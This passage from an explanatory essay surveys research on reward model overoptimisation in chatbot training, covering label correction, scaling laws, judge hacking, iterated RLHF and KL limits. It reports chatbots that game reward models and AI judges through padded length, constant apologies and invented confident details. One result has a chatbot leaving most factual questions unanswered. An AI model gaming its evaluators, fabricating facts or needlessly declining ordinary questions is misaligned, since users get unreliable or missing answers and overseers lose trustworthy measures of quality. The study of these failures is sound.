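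Subtracting the average gap corrects only the average. If the admissions officer gives grades a weight of .6 and the test .8 when she rates quickly, but .8 and .6 when she rates carefully, her average gap may still be zero. An analyst can correct her weights by fitting a regression to the gaps in the files she rated both ways. The regression would give grades −.2 and the test +.2, and subtracting these from her fast weights yields her careful ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method works for regression weights as well as averages. Neither version can correct an error that depends on something nobody coded.

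For a neural network, developers can apply the same correction to the penalty that training reduces. They calculate the penalty on all the cheap labels. Then, for the cases that have both kinds of label, they add the penalty on the good labels minus the penalty on the cheap ones. *DeDPO* (2026) proves that the result equals, on average, the penalty with good labels throughout, no matter how bad the cheap labels are. The result may still be imprecise when there are few good labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to a reward model with human labels for 1% to 10% of the comparisons. In its main tests, the cheap labels are human choices reversed at random, so they are noisy but lack the consistent bias of a hurried rater. Another test uses an AI labeller that differs from people mainly on style, which is closer to a hurried rater's bias.

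### Searching for high scores

Suppose a model's score for an answer is the considered verdict plus an unrelated error, and each has a variance of 1. The model's validity is then .71, which is good by the standards of the bootstrapping studies. An AI writes 100 answers to a question and submits the one with the highest score. On average, that score is about 3.5 points above the mean, but the considered verdict is only about 1.8 points above it, because choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the answer's favour. The submitted answer is still better than average, but only half of the gain in score is real. That fraction is the variance of the verdicts divided by the variance of the scores.

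Training against the model can do serious harm when the model makes larger errors on answers unlike any that the person judged. Suppose all the judged answers had 100 to 400 words, longer ones were usually better, and the model learned to add half a point per 100 words. It would then score an answer of 3,000 words 13 points higher than one of 400, although the person would not have finished reading the longer one. A random sample of ordinary answers would not reveal this error. An AI in training tries many variations and repeats whatever scores well, so it can find scoring errors that almost never occur on ordinary answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores, so the chatbot kept apologising and training collapsed.

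Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure this effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the person and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of these labels to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a chatbot against one of these smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the larger model's score rose and then fell.

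They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities it gives to answers before and after. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score was approximately

best of n answers: d(α − βd)  
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For the best of n answers, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

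The large reward model always preferred the answer with the higher true score, so it was a perfectly reliable judge. The reward models trained on its choices still failed under optimisation. Removing the noise from a person's judgments, which is the main benefit of bootstrapping, therefore does not protect against this problem. More comparisons and larger reward models helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. One person could make 2,000 fast comparisons in about 17 hours, but would need a working year if each comparison took an hour.

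*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

### Two equally accurate models, two different chatbots

In more recent experiments, true quality has sometimes levelled off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots against reward models, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. They measured true quality by the average score of two larger reward models. By the end of training, this true score had stopped improving, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in the score used for training was not matched by a gain in the true score.

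Wang and colleagues built one of their reward models on a Qwen language model and another on a Llama model. Both learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate, at just under 80% on new pairs. The researchers then asked the chatbots factual questions, as well as questions about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Chatbot | Trained against | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
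|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | (before this training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | (before this training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama model gave them to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look the answer up. Bootstrapping studies measure accuracy on a fixed set of cases, and by that measure the two models were interchangeable. A developer who looked only at accuracy could not have predicted that the Qwen model would produce a chatbot that makes things up and the Llama model one that avoids answering.

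Better judges reduce the problem without removing it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer at once. Chatbots trained against either kind eventually got very high scores from their own judge. By a stronger judge's ratings, those trained against the quick judges became very poor, while those trained against the reasoning judges reached a higher peak and then declined less. In Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, small models learned to get fixed AI judges to accept more of their mathematics answers, but their accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points. The models exploited the more accurate judges less. There was little accuracy to gain, since training one of the models on the correct answers raised its accuracy by only about 5 points.

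### Repeated items

A developer can show people some comparisons twice to measure how noisy their judgments are, and use the result to decide whether to buy more fast judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If the comparisons were equally hard, about one label in five went against that person's usual choice. These figures are rough because so few people took part.

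Slight preferences were the least consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. That makes the test less noisy, but as a chatbot improves, more comparisons will probably be between two good answers, where preferences are slight.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for inconsistency in existing data that has no repeated items. In one data set, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. But similar prompts can deserve different scores, so differences between a rater's scores for the same prompt are better evidence of noise.

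Having people judge the same items again cannot reveal a consistent bias, so the developer also needs them to reconsider some of those items at length and explain any changes in their judgments, in case their values have shifted.

### Fresh judgments on the AI's own outputs

If a chatbot has learned to write 3,000-word answers, having people judge some of them can correct the reward model's mistake. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this over four rounds. In each round, the latest chatbot wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 requests, a large reward model labelled them in place of a person, and a smaller reward model learned from the labels. Training against the first-round reward model eventually left the chatbot worse than it had been at the start. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred. Keeping the labels from all rounds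 and restarting each time from the original chatbot worked best, because chatbots that had already exploited a reward model were hard to repair. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

Wang and colleagues instead checked outputs during training. For a random share of answers, they replaced the reward model's score with the true score and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had greatly overrated the answer. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, even though the expected penalty was the same. Other AI judges preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original's 66.6% of the time with no checks, 67.2% when 2% of answers were checked, and 71.4% when 20% were. Two common remedies did worse than no checks, at 60.4% for penalizing length and 61.4% for using the lower of two reward models' scores.

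These checks were easy because another model did them. Each training run produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% of them took some 61,000 true scores. A person spending an hour on each would need about 30 years of full-time work. Checking 2% would still take three years, and it brought almost no benefit in this experiment.

Both experiments also used a judge whose labels were correct by definition. New judgments from a hurried person would correct the reward model's mistakes in predicting her fast judgments, but a chatbot could still learn to exploit whatever she misses by hurrying.

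### Limits on optimisation

A developer can also stop training early or penalise the AI for moving far from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how far it is worth going. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that a judged answer is relevant to a new request, the gain in true quality is at most

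σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a developer cannot expect to do better than choosing the best relevant answer among them. This ceiling rises very slowly as M grows. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Once K exceeds about ln(pM), moving the AI further from its starting point brings no gain that the data can support.

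In tests with a reward model in place of the person, the best true score grew with M roughly as the formula implies, even after random noise had reversed a third of the labels. However, the noise had no consistent bias, and Aouad and colleagues selected among answers from a fixed model instead of training one. The formula therefore gives a rough idea of how far a developer could safely train against a model of unbiased raters. The safe distance may be shorter if the raters are hurried.

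Limiting how far training moves an AI does not improve the reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance. They also point out that a targeted change can substantially alter an AI's behaviour without moving it far in KL distance.

The reward model's score keeps rising during training, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop. The developer could instead periodically estimate the average considered rating of the chatbot's current answers, using the correction described above. With 100 considered and 2,100 fast ratings at each check, the difference between two checks would have a standard error of about .16, so the developer would probably miss a decline of much less than .3 points. Each check would also need new considered ratings, because the gap between readers' fast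 and considered judgments will have widened if the chatbot has learned to impress hurried readers.
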